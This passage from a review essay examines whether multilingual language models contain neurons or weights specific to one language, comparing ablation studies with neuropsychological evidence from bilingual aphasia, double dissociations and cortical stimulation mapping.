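The next step in CRANE weakens the argument. For each neuron, CRANE collects the relevance values from many texts in one language and calculates their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few texts produce extreme values. It links the neuron to a language if the kurtosis is high for that language and low for the others. Kurtosis ignores the average size of the contribution, so a neuron that contributes heavily and equally to every Chinese sentence would score low. CRANE therefore does not really rank neurons by contribution, and it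 too relies on the ablation that follows.

Le and Li removed the selected neurons from the smallest LLaMA-2 model by setting their outputs to zero. They then gave the model a different multiple-choice exam in each language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Neurons removed | English exam | Chinese exam | Vietnamese exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
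| Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |

Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese exam score the most, but the English score also fell by more than 10 points. Removing the English neurons lowered the English score by 11 points and the Vietnamese score by 9. Removing the Chinese neurons, however, lowered the Vietnamese score more than the Chinese score. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered the Chinese score by about 3 points, roughly twice as much as removing the Chinese neurons did.

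Even the English result depends on how one measures the loss. The exams have four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. The intact model scored about 21 points above that in English and 12 points above it in Vietnamese. Removing the English neurons eliminated just over half of this margin in English and about three quarters of it in Vietnamese.

The clearest result came when Le and Li removed the same neurons from the chat version of the model in a follow-up. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 12 points, the English score by 3 and the Chinese score by 2. But when the chat model wrote answers and another model graded them from 1 to 10, removing the English neurons lowered the Vietnamese grade by 3.8 and the English grade by only 2.0.

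Le and Li conclude that neurons can be selective for a language without being exclusive to it, and that their method identifies neurons that are functionally necessary. Their data support this for Vietnamese and, less firmly, for English, but not for Chinese. Le and Li do not claim that the neurons store a language.

They also tested neurons selected by LAPE and found that removing them had almost no effect on the exams. This need not contradict Tang and colleagues, whose clearest results concerned perplexity. A neuron that helps a model spell Vietnamese words may be useless for choosing among four answers. But the type of test cannot fully explain the difference, because removing the neurons hardly harmed the written answers either, and slightly improved the Chinese ones. Model size may also matter, since Tang and colleagues had graded written answers from a model ten times as large.

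### Neurons that languages share

LAPE records only whether an activation is positive. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 2 and 4 on French text and between 0.5 and 1.5 on text in any other language. Its activation alone would be enough to identify French text. But the neuron fires on every token in every language, so its entropy is maximal and LAPE does not select it as language-specific.

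*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a search that can find such a neuron. For each pair of languages, it calculates how far the neuron's two ranges of activation overlap:

overlap(j, k) = ∫ min[pⱼ(v), pₖ(v)] dv

Here pₖ(v) describes how often the activation takes the value v in language k. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. The method then splits the languages into two groups that overlap as little as possible and links the neuron to the smaller group, which may contain more than one language. It keeps the neurons with the lowest overlaps, typically the bottom 1%.

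The researchers disabled these neurons by replacing each activation with the neuron's average over the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, a more recent Meta model, disabling the neurons linked to a single language more than tripled perplexity in that language on average, and raised it by less than 1% in other languages. As a control, the researchers shifted the activations of random neurons by a comparable distance. This increased perplexity by only about 1% in both the target language and the others, so the damage depended on which neurons were altered.

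The study's selectivity score divides the damage in the target languages by the average damage in the others. On Wikipedia text, the new method scored 273.7 and LAPE scored 22.8. When the other languages are barely damaged, the score divides by a number close to zero, so small differences can change it enormously. Damage per neuron is a steadier measure, and in the target language it was 4.9 times as high for the new method as for LAPE. The type of ablation also favoured the new method. When the researchers set activations to zero instead, the new method's neurons still did more damage than LAPE's in five of the seven languages, but less in Chinese and Japanese.

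The new search also helps explain why Tang and colleagues linked only 836 neurons in the largest LLaMA-2 to English, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, 70% of the English-only neurons that the new method found have a negative average activation on English text, so a search for positive activations will tend to miss them. Replacing their activations with averages from other languages more than quadrupled English perplexity, while setting them to zero raised it by only about 1%. Tang and colleagues had suggested a different explanation for the low count, that the dominant language of the training text needs fewer neurons of its own.

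In Llama-3.1-8B, 93.3% of the neurons that the method linked to Chinese were also linked to at least one other language, and 57.6% were linked to Chinese and Japanese only. Disabling the 27 neurons specific to Chinese had almost no effect, but disabling the 232 linked only to Chinese and Japanese multiplied perplexity by about 3.5 in Chinese and 2.5 in Japanese. The study attributes the overlap to characters shared by the two writing systems, which fits the evidence from Verma and colleagues about scripts.

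Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, seem to find the opposite. They compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each type of text, they zeroed the 2% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on it. In Mistral-7B, the largest model, removing the Chinese neurons made Chinese perplexity more than 5,000 times as high as removing random neurons did, and raised English perplexity by about 1%. The sets of neurons for the four types of text hardly overlapped.

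The two findings are compatible, because Armstrong and colleagues did not include Japanese. A neuron used for both Chinese and Japanese would appear specific to Chinese in their comparison. The selection method also accounts for part of the separation between the sets, since a neuron with most of its activity on Chinese cannot also have most of it on Spanish. In all of these searches, a neuron is specific only relative to the languages compared.

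Armstrong and colleagues repeated the search with groups of school subjects, such as biomedical science and the humanities, and found no neuron with more than 60% of its activity in one group. Yet a simple classifier could identify the subject from the network's activations over 85% of the time, so the information was present without a separate group of neurons for it. Their explanation is that Chinese and English texts consist of different tokens, so training on one language leaves unchanged many of the weights useful for the other, whereas English texts about biology and physics use largely the same words.

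Both studies show that certain neurons behave differently in some languages and that the models need them to predict text in those languages. The distribution-aware study also used its neurons to change a model's output language. It describes them as encoding language-specific information, and Armstrong and colleagues describe theirs as carrying capabilities. Both descriptions suggest that the neurons store knowledge of a language, but the reading tests in the distribution-aware study are evidence against a strong version of that claim. Before the ablation, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 47% of multiple-choice questions about short passages, on a test where guessing gives 25%. Removing a language's own neurons lowered the score in that language by about 5 points on average, or 22% of the model's margin over guessing. The model retained much of its reading comprehension even though its perplexity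 had more than tripled, so most of its knowledge of the language must have remained outside those neurons.

### Lesioned models and brain scans

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares damaged models with human brains. The researchers removed individual weights instead of whole neurons from six models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families.

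They trained a separate copy of each model further on English, Chinese or French novels. The English books were *Jane Eyre* and *Pride and Prejudice*. During this training, they calculated the importance of each weight θ for language L:

I_L(θ) = |θ| × Σₜ |∂Loss_L/∂θ⁽ᵗ⁾|

where t counts the training steps. A weight scores highly if it is large and the error was sensitive to it throughout training. The formula resembles the gradient estimate above, except that it discards the sign. It therefore cannot distinguish a weight whose removal would do harm from one whose removal would help.

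From these scores they defined two kinds of region. The core region contains the 1% of weights with the highest total importance across the three languages. For the language-specific regions, they ranked every weight within each language on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

S_French = P_French − max(P_English, P_Chinese)

and likewise for the other languages. A weight that ranks at 0.95 for French, 0.60 for English and 0.50 for Chinese scores 0.35 for French. One that ranks at 0.99 in all three scores zero, however much French relies on it. The researchers took the top 1% by this score as the region for each language. They applied the percentages separately within each layer and type of component, so that no single layer took all the damage, and set the selected weights to zero in the original models.

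The core lesion raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on English Wikipedia text from 6.75 to 3,792,672.75. A model that gave equal probability to every token in Qwen's vocabulary of about 150,000 would have a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model did far worse, so it must have been assigning high probabilities to the wrong tokens. Its internal representations of the three languages, which had formed distinct clusters, also partly merged. Simple classifiers that predicted sentence structure from these representations became less accurate in all three languages. The language-specific lesions caused milder and more selective damage and left the clusters separate.

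To relate these lesions to the brain, Cui and colleagues used existing scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes, each in their native language (49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French). The researchers gave the same text to each model and recorded the activity of its final layer. They then fitted a separate equation for each small region of each listener's cortex to predict the scanner signal from the model's activity. They tested each equation on a held-back part of the recording by measuring the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity.

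Core lesions reduced this correlation by an average of 60.32% across the brain. Language-specific lesions had smaller effects, which were largest when the lesion matched the listener's language. Removing English or French weights affected predictions for both English and French listeners more than for Chinese listeners. Cui and colleagues conclude that comprehension relies on a shared system that contains parts specialized for particular languages.

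The difference in size between the two effects is weak evidence for this, because how the regions were chosen partly guarantees it. The core region consists of the model's most important weights. The language-specific regions consist of the weights whose importance differs most between languages, and some of those may matter little even in their own language.

The random control has a related problem. Cui and colleagues also zeroed randomly chosen weights to check that the loss did not come merely from removing 1% of the network. But the importance formula tends to select large weights, while a random sample will contain mostly smaller ones. A better control would remove random weights of the same size as those the formula selects. The researchers acknowledge that a lesioned model might predict brain activity badly simply because it has stopped working. They suggest varying the size of the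 lesion and comparing it with other lesions that damage the model's predictions equally.

The researchers found that the models need the core weights to predict text, and that predicting a listener's brain activity depends more on weights linked to that listener's language than on weights linked to another. They note that "language-specific" does not mean that only one language uses a weight. Their conclusions about the brain go further than the experiment supports. They lesioned the models, but all the listeners were healthy. Each person heard only their native language, so the scans cannot show whether a bilingual person's two languages use different tissue.

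### Language or subject matter

The French weights in that study were those that mattered for two novels, Camus's *L'Étranger* and Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Some of them might have more to do with nineteenth-century narrative than with French. Texts in different languages tend to be about different things, so a search for language-specific components can easily find content-specific ones too.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate neurons linked to a culture from those linked to its language. They applied LAPE to Wikipedia text in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian, and then to 85.2 million tokens about the associated cultures, including proverbs, social norms, literature and answers to values surveys. Each time, they selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. On average across four models,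 56.7% of the neurons they linked to a culture were not linked to its language.

The researchers then zeroed the culture neurons and measured perplexity on other texts from the cultural collection. Removing all of a culture's neurons raised perplexity the most. Removing only the "pure" culture neurons, those not linked to the language, produced about 76.3% of that effect. Removing random neurons had almost no effect, and removing one culture's neurons had little effect on texts from other cultures.

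Namazifard and Galke infer that models encode cultural knowledge in distinct groups of neurons that are largely separate from language. Their data support the claims that these neurons are more active on the cultural texts and that the model needs them to predict such texts, but not that the neurons store the knowledge. It is also uncertain whether the neurons respond to culture. One of the survey items is a German sentence about the importance of family. A neuron that responds to it might be responding to German values, or just to German in a style that Wikipedia seldom uses. In the second case, the neuron could fall below the cut-off for language neurons on Wikipedia text and be misclassified as a pure culture neuron. A stronger test would use English texts about German life and German texts about life in China.

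The researchers also report that no neuron was specific to all six cultures at once, and take this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But their method could hardly have found such a neuron, because they kept only the neurons with the lowest entropy, and a neuron that fires equally often on texts from every culture has the highest possible entropy.

If more than 40% of the neurons linked to a culture are also linked to its language, removing "Persian neurons" may make the model worse at predicting Persian proverbs for reasons that have little to do with Persian grammar.

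Armstrong and colleagues found a similar problem with computer code. They removed the code neurons from each of their three models, then tested the models on arithmetic word problems written in ordinary English. Accuracy fell by 16 to 24 percentage points more than it did when random neurons were removed. Removing the English neurons lowered one model's accuracy by 13 points and made little difference to the other two. The code neurons were labeled that way because they were most active on code, but the models also needed them for mathematics. Tests on only code, English, Spanish and Chinese would not have revealed this.

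### Removing language in general

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for units that support language as a whole rather than a single language. They borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of an individual brain by comparing its responses to sentences and to strings of made-up words. They showed each model 240 twelve-word English sentences and 240 strings of twelve made-up words, then selected the 1% of units whose activations were most consistently higher for sentences.

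A unit in this study is one number in the residual stream after a given layer, not a feed-forward neuron. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 of these numbers after each, so it has 131,072 units. Setting a unit to zero erases whatever the layers up to that point had added to it.

Intact models continued the phrase "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the language units, Llama-3.1-8B produced "of An O of An O of". It still completed the sentence correctly when they removed the same number of randomly chosen units. Across ten models, removing language units that made up just 0.125% of the total greatly lowered scores on tests of grammar and general language understanding, while random removal had little effect. Scores fell much more for judging whether a sentence is grammatical than for deciding whether a passage contains the answer to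 a question.

The researchers conclude that models contain specialized language units that play a causal role in language. Their data show that these units are more active on sentences and that the models need them for language tasks. It is less clear that the units are specialized, because some might be vital to everything the network does. Comparing them with random units does little to rule this out, since a random sample will contain few such vital units. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the most active 0.1% of neurons from their own experiments because removing them damaged performance on every type of text.

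Showing that the units serve language in particular would require finding another ability that survives their removal. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite patients with damage only to the language areas who could still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. They searched ten models for separate units for demanding reasoning and for understanding beliefs, and found evidence of reasoning units in three models and of belief units in four. But they could not reproduce the patients' pattern by removing the language units. A patient who no longer understands the word "seven" can still work with written numerals, but these models receive every problem as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot perform any task given in words.

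## Does a larger loss in one language show a separate place for it?

Suppose a researcher ablates part of a model, and the model then does much worse in Hindi but still does well in English. To conclude that the part is specific to Hindi, the researcher must assume that the loss in Hindi is larger on a fair measure and that the part does work required only for Hindi. Both assumptions can be false when the part serves the two languages equally.

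### Equal damage, unequal losses

Imagine a bilingual speaker who uses one shared component for both languages. Whether the speaker gets a word right depends on a margin, m, which measures how far the evidence for the right word outweighs the evidence for the wrong ones. A logistic function turns the margin into accuracy:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Accuracy is 50% at a margin of 0, rises steeply as the margin grows, and levels off as it approaches 100%. Suppose the margin is 4 in the stronger language and 1.5 in the weaker one, and damage to the shared component subtracts 2 from both.

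| Language | Margin before | Accuracy before | Margin after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 4 | 98% | 2 | 88% |
| Weaker | 1.5 | 82% | −0.5 | 38% |

The stronger language loses 10 percentage points and the weaker one 44. A doctor would probably write that this patient had kept one language and lost much of the other, although the damage weakened both by the same amount. The stronger language loses fewer points because it started with more margin. This could explain some of the first-language advantage that Kuzmina and colleagues found in late learners.

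A language's share of a language model's training text plays the role that proficiency plays in a bilingual speaker. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, shows the effect of training frequency in a small network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. The network learned 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and half the items of each kind appeared 20 times as often as the other half. The frequent items reached a large margin sooner. When Bullinaria then cut connections at random, the network lost the rare items first, although it had no part reserved for the frequent ones.

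Besides frequency, training on similar items also had an effect. In a related network that learned to read English words aloud, extra practice on "dint" improved performance on "tint", while practice on "pint", whose vowel sounds different, made performance on "tint" worse. By analogy, a language with little training text may withstand damage better than its share of the data suggests if the data also includes several closely related languages.

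LLaMA-2 learned mostly from English, so any damage might hurt its other languages more. The evidence for this is mixed. When Le and Li removed random neurons, scores fell on average by 2.1 points on the English exam, 2.7 on the Chinese exam and 1.0 on the Vietnamese exam.

### How the scale changes the answer

In the worked example, the weaker language suffered more when the loss is measured by accuracy, but the stronger language suffered more when it is measured by the proportional increase in errors. Errors in the stronger language rise from 1.8% to 11.9%, more than six times as many, while errors in the weaker language rise from 18% to 62%, about three times as many. The two losses are equal when measured in log odds, the scale of the margin itself.

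Perplexity and log-likelihood, the usual measures for models, create further disagreements. Suppose a model's margin for the right next word is 1 in its stronger language and −2 in its weaker one, and an ablation again subtracts 2 from both. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every word has the same margin and that the model picks words in proportion to the probabilities it gives them.

| Measure | Stronger language | Weaker language |
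|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% to 27% | 12% to 2% |
| Loss of accuracy in points | 46 | 10 |
| Fall in log-likelihood per word | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| Perplexity after ÷ perplexity before | 2.7 | 6.6 |

The stronger language now loses more accuracy, because the weaker one had little left to lose, but the weaker language shows the larger loss in log-likelihood and perplexity. Those two measures keep worsening as the probability the model gives to the right word approaches zero.

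The last two rows always agree when log-likelihood is averaged per token, since the perplexity ratio is e raised to the average fall. They can disagree when researchers add up log-likelihood over whole sentences. Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 40 in Hindi, and an ablation lowers log-likelihood by 1.0 per token in English and 0.7 in Hindi. The perplexity ratio is 2.7 in English and 2.0 in Hindi, so the loss looks larger in English. Over the whole sentence, log-likelihood falls by 20 in English and 28 in Hindi, so the loss looks larger in Hindi.

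Measuring every loss in log odds would be fair only if damage subtracted a fixed amount from each margin. Bullinaria found that removing random connections from a large network acts more like multiplying every margin by the same fraction. If damage halves a margin of 4 in the stronger language and 1.5 in the weaker one, the stronger language loses more in log odds (2 against 0.75), but the weaker one loses more accuracy (14 points against 10). A researcher would therefore need to know how the damage works before choosing a fair scale.

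The same problem arises in studies of healthy people, where experimental psychologists often infer two mental processes when a change in conditions, such as time pressure, affects one task more than another. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, object that this inference treats the score as a linear function of the underlying process, which cannot be right for a score with a floor or a ceiling. They reanalysed data from 9 papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning, assuming only that scores move in a consistent direction as the underlying process changes. Much of the evidence for two processes in reasoning disappeared, as did most of it in category learning.

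### Why neuropsychologists want double dissociations

Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the problem in brain research to Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Lashley reported in 1930 that destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of up to half the cortex. A rat missing 30% of its cortex would therefore show a dissociation between the two mazes, but this would not be evidence that each maze had its own region.

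In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a way to test whether one ability is impaired only because it is more vulnerable to damage. In his example, damage to the temporal lobes impairs discrimination by sight but not by touch. This might only mean that sight is more vulnerable than touch. But if damage elsewhere impairs touch and not sight, vulnerability alone can't explain both results. Teuber called this pattern a double dissociation.

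In memory research, such a pair led researchers to question a theory. In the 1960s psychologists believed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. A patient known as HM fitted this theory, since he could repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice said KF's case was theoretically impossible when he first heard of it, but because of it researchers began to look for a second route into long-term memory.

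Shallice later showed that a loosely defined double dissociation can still come from one system. For example, two hypothetical patients might each have known English and French equally well.

| Patient | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| A, mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| B, severe damage | 20% | 40% |

A does better in English than in French, and B does better in French than in English, but B does worse than A in both languages. If English withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while French declines steadily, two degrees of damage to a single shared system explain all four scores. Shallice calls this kind of apparent double dissociation a resource artefact.

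He guards against this by comparing the patients within each language. If A does better than B in English but worse in French, different amounts of damage to a single system can't explain the result, provided that more damage never improves a score. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this pattern as long as higher scores stay higher, because the pattern depends only on which patient did better on each test.

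Even then, the comparison assumes that both patients had the same mental organization before their injuries. Davies lists this among the basic assumptions of the field, but it is harder to justify for bilingual people, who differ in when they learned each language and how well they knew it. If French was A's weaker language and English was B's, A could score worse in French and B worse in English after identical strokes. Ablation avoids this problem because a researcher can damage two copies of the same model in different places.

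### Double dissociations without separate parts

The crossed pattern rules out one system with one level of damage, but other arrangements can produce it. The best-known demonstration involves two patients with reading disorders, CAV and PW. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words correctly, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words correctly. Each outperformed the other on one kind of word, so the pair passes Shallice's test.

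Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined the same contrast in a network with no separate components for concrete and abstract words. According to Bullinaria, the network learned 40 words and had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. A small set of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and moved an imprecise meaning closer to that of a known word. Concrete words had more features than abstract ones, so the clean-up units had more information to use.

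Cutting connections early in the path from letters to meaning mostly harmed abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mostly harmed concrete words. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, but to different degrees. French and English could likewise both need the same two groups of neurons but depend on them to different degrees.

Bullinaria does not think that this overturns the traditional inference. The two places that Plaut damaged did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and the remaining dispute is over whether to call them modules. That dispute matters for claims about where a language resides, because French can rely more heavily on a place without being the only language that uses it.

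Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tried a simpler design, with letters connected directly to meanings and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each network, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. Damage to the connections between letters and meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more.

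They conclude that damage to a single set of connections can produce both halves of a double dissociation. But their criterion was lenient, because it only required some copies to fall on each side of equality, however small the difference. Random damage will almost always produce this pattern when the average difference is small.

Scatter becomes a serious problem when researchers publish only the extreme cases. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. The same could happen with bilingual patients. If damage to one shared system produced gaps between patients' two languages that followed a bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, about 23 of every 1,000 patients would be more than 20 points worse in their first language,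 and another 23 in their second. If journals printed only those 46 cases, readers would see a double dissociation and none of the results between the extremes. Plaut raised the same concern about single-case studies, because lesions of equal size in his network had varied effects.

Searches for language-specific neurons carry a similar risk. Among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will seem to respond more to French by chance in any sample of text. Researchers can guard against this by choosing neurons using one set of texts and measuring the damage on another.

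Small networks create another artefact. In Bullinaria's network with 30 hidden units, the signal from a single unit was often larger than the total reaching an output, so losing one unit could wipe out some items and spare others arbitrarily. This rarely happened in a version with 100 hidden units. He and the psychologist Nick Chater had earlier found that apparent double dissociations became single ones as networks grew larger and processing was spread over more units.

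Bullinaria eventually obtained a crossed pattern in a larger network by making irregular items appear about 30 times as often as regular ones, so that frequency protected the irregular items and regularity protected the rest. Removing hidden units and removing connections upset this balance at different rates. The result took careful tuning, but natural languages have a similar balance because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often. A model's languages can also differ in both the amount of training text and the regularity of their grammar.

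Chater illustrates the argument with food allergies in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003). One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. The two foods share almost all of the same digestive machinery and differ in a few chemical details, but someone who knew no anatomy might infer two digestive systems from these cases. Two languages might also share nearly everything except a small component each, and damage to those components could produce a sharp double dissociation.

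### Counting processes

The most general criticism is logical. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and that researchers wrongly assume a variable can affect one process without affecting the others. They propose looking instead for a reversed association, in which two scores sometimes move together and sometimes in opposite directions. They returned to the question in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003).

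| Ablation | English score | French score |
|---|---|---|
| Few French neurons | 90% | 60% |
| Many French neurons | 85% | 30% |
| English neurons | 50% | 65% |

Both scores fall between the first and second rows, but English falls and French rises between the first and third. Kadlec and van Rooij explain in *Beyond Existence* why one process cannot produce both changes. Let p be how well that process works, and let g₁(p) and g₂(p) be the two scores. If each function only rises or only falls as p increases, the scores must always move together or always move in opposite directions. If both scores can only rise with p, a crossed pattern like Shallice's is enough to reject a single process. Researchers need the reversed association when they are unsure whether each score rises or falls with p, as they may be with ablation, which occasionally improves a score.

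A reversed association still does not show that the processes are independent. Kadlec and van Rooij give an example with two processes, where p₂ = −p₁². One task's score is p₁ + p₂, or p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. Another task's score depends only on p₁ and keeps rising. The two scores therefore rise together at first and then move in opposite directions, even though p₁ completely determines p₂.

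Finding that two things vary inside a network doesn't establish that they are separate systems or that they occupy separate places. *State-trace analysis* (2014) reports simulations with a simple recurrent network, which keeps a trace of what it has just processed. Changing only the network's learning rate could produce the pattern that researchers usually interpret as evidence for two processes.

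Davies accepts that double dissociations prove nothing by logic alone, but denies that neuropsychologists ever depended on such a proof. Teuber did write that a double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof", but later researchers treated the argument as a practical one. Davies sees it as an inference to the best explanation, like most arguments in science. The evidence shifts support from one theory to another, and an alternative matters only if it explains the case at least as well. Chater is more sceptical of the general principle, but he agrees that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence when a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it.

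The defence is sound, but it implies that the strength of the evidence from a double dissociation depends on how plausible the other explanations are. For a language model trained on very unequal amounts of text in each language, one plausible alternative is that the languages rely on shared parts to different degrees.

### Electrical stimulation in bilingual patients

The strongest evidence for separate sites in people comes from awake surgery, in which surgeons stimulate the cortex while patients name pictures in each language. Any disruption to naming stops soon after the current does, so each patient can serve as their own baseline, unlike stroke patients.

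George Ojemann and Harry Whitaker mapped two bilingual patients in this way in 1978. The current disrupted naming in both languages at sites in the centre of each patient's language area. At some sites around this centre, in the frontal and parietal lobes, it disrupted naming in only one language, so each language partly used areas that the other did not.

Later surgeons have found similar mixtures. Rapport, Tan and Whitaker (1983) studied people who spoke Chinese and English, using stimulation, the Wada test (in which doctors briefly anaesthetize one side of the brain), and the pattern of loss and recovery after strokes. All the patients depended on the left hemisphere for the languages tested, and the right hemisphere showed no consistent sign of extra involvement.

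French surgeons who mapped 40 bilingual patients over 15 years found that most language sites, each under a square centimetre, served both languages. The other sites affected only one language, in either one or two tasks. The maps changed the surgical plan for 18 of the 40 patients. Most patients in the large study that Cargnelutti and colleagues describe also had both shared and language-specific sites.

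Few patients have been studied so far. *Epilepsy and Bilingualism. A Systematic Review* (2019) found ten mapping studies covering 71 bilingual people with epilepsy. Six used stimulation, and others used brain scans or other measurements, which cannot show whether a language depends on the active region.

Surgeons also rely on a negative result when they call a site language-specific. Belkhir, Garcea and colleagues (2026), in *Causal parametric language mapping with electrical stimulation during awake neurosurgery*, describe the long-standing rule that a site is uninvolved in a task if stimulating it causes no errors. So when surgeons call a site English-only, they mean they saw errors in English and too few in the other language to count as involvement.

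In the logistic example, that rule could make shared sites look specific to one language. Suppose the current subtracts 2 from both margins, as before, so the patient makes errors on 12% of trials in the stronger language and 62% in the weaker one. The surgeon tests each language three times and records an effect after two or more errors. About 65% of these shared sites would seem to serve only the weaker language, and about 1% only the stronger. If a difference in proficiency were the only cause, nearly all one-language sites would therefore seem to serve the weaker language. Ojemann and Whitaker's patients had separate sites for each language, which is evidence against this explanation.

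Chance errors could make shared sites appear to serve only one language. If the current causes errors on half the trials in each language, the procedure labels a quarter of shared sites as serving only the first language and another quarter as serving only the second. Repeating the procedure and keeping only the sites that get the same label twice would cut each figure to about 6%. Surgeons have limited time to repeat the procedure, and centres do not follow a standard protocol.

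Ojemann and Whitaker found sites shared by both languages in the centre of the language area and sites specific to one language around its edge. The brain may arrange two languages this way, but the pattern could also come from differences in how strongly the current disrupts naming. If the disruption is severe at the centre, both languages will fail there, however proficient the patient is in each. If it is weaker towards the edge, differences in proficiency or chance errors could more easily make only one language fail.

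The sites that affected one language in both of two tasks are harder to dismiss, because chance is less likely to produce the same result twice. Patients' illnesses are another concern, since tumours growing into brain tissue often cause language to reorganize. *Transient selective aphasia in highly proficient bilinguals triggered by electrical stimulation* (2025) raises this problem and describes two patients who had only small benign lesions in the left temporal lobe. Both were highly proficient in Basque and Spanish and switched between them daily, yet stimulating the upper part of that lobe briefly caused aphasia in only one language. Tumour effects and a large gap in proficiency are therefore unlikely explanations, though two patients are too few to show how common such sites are.

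Together, the stimulation studies make it likely that some small patches of cortex matter more to one language than to another. They are also evidence against each language having a wholly separate region, since most sites in the largest series served both languages.

### What a fair test needs in a model

Researchers can repeat an ablation thousands of times under different conditions, so they can rule out most of the rival explanations above.

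The simplest way to match baselines is to compare test items on which the intact model does equally well in both languages. However, English sentences that are as hard for the model as ordinary Hindi ones may be unusual in other ways. A better method, though it takes more compute, would be to train two models, one on 90% English and 10% Hindi and the other on 10% English and 90% Hindi. If the same kind of ablation always hurts whichever language had less text, the vulnerability comes from the amount of training text and not from a separate place for Hindi.

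Lesion size matters because lesions of a single size can test two languages at different points on their curves of score against damage. The researcher should ablate small, medium and large sets of neurons and plot the Hindi score against the English score after each. A single shared resource can explain the results if those for every kind of lesion lie on one rising curve, but not if one lesion leaves English better and Hindi worse than another does. Two lesions that differ only in their effect on Hindi are weaker evidence against a shared resource, because English may be in a range where more damage doesn't change its score.

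*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* includes part of such a test. It varies the number of neurons removed, compares search methods at equal numbers, and measures the damage on texts that weren't used to select the neurons. Selectivity fell steadily as more neurons were removed, so a selectivity score means little without the number removed.

Random controls should match the chosen components in number and be about as large and as active. Some should also do as much overall harm, a comparison that Cui and colleagues suggested but had not made. Lesions aimed at other languages are just as important. Researchers should report the effect of every lesion on every language, because a crossed pattern requires at least two lesions and two languages.

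Le and Li's exam results for their base model nearly cross, but not convincingly. The Vietnamese score was clearly lower after removing the Vietnamese neurons than after removing the English ones, but the English score was almost the same in both cases. This might simply be because the Vietnamese lesion was more damaging and Vietnamese was the more fragile language.

The neurons from the distribution-aware search pass this test more clearly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the English, French, Spanish, Indonesian and Vietnamese lesions each seriously damaged the matching language and, on average, hardly affected the others. The English lesion therefore harmed English more than the French lesion did, and the French lesion harmed French more than the English lesion did. This holds for log-likelihood, perplexity and log perplexity. A difference in the languages' overall fragility cannot explain that result,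 but unequal reliance on neurons that several languages use still could.

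## Losing a language or losing control over it

A network component can matter far more for French than for English without storing any knowledge of French. It may help select French or keep English from interfering. Pitres similarly proposed that patients could lose control over a language without losing the language itself. The best evidence for this comes from a woman whom Paradis and two colleagues described in 1982, who could still produce her missing language when translating into it.

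### The case of A.D.

A.D. was a 48-year-old nun who spoke fluent French and Arabic. A moped accident in Morocco bruised the left side of her brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. At first she had complete aphasia, and then she managed a few words of Arabic. After she was flown to a hospital in France, her two languages began to alternate. *Neuromodulatory Control and Language Recovery in Bilingual Aphasia* (Sajid, Friston and colleagues, 2020) summarizes her record day by day, labelling the languages only as L1 and L2, and two consecutive days are enough to show the alternation.

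| Task | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking and naming pictures | Better in L1 | Better in L2 |
| Translating from L1 into L2 | Good | Poor |
| Translating from L2 into L1 | Bad | Excellent |
| Repeating words | Normal in both | Normal in both |
| Understanding speech | Good in both | Good in both |

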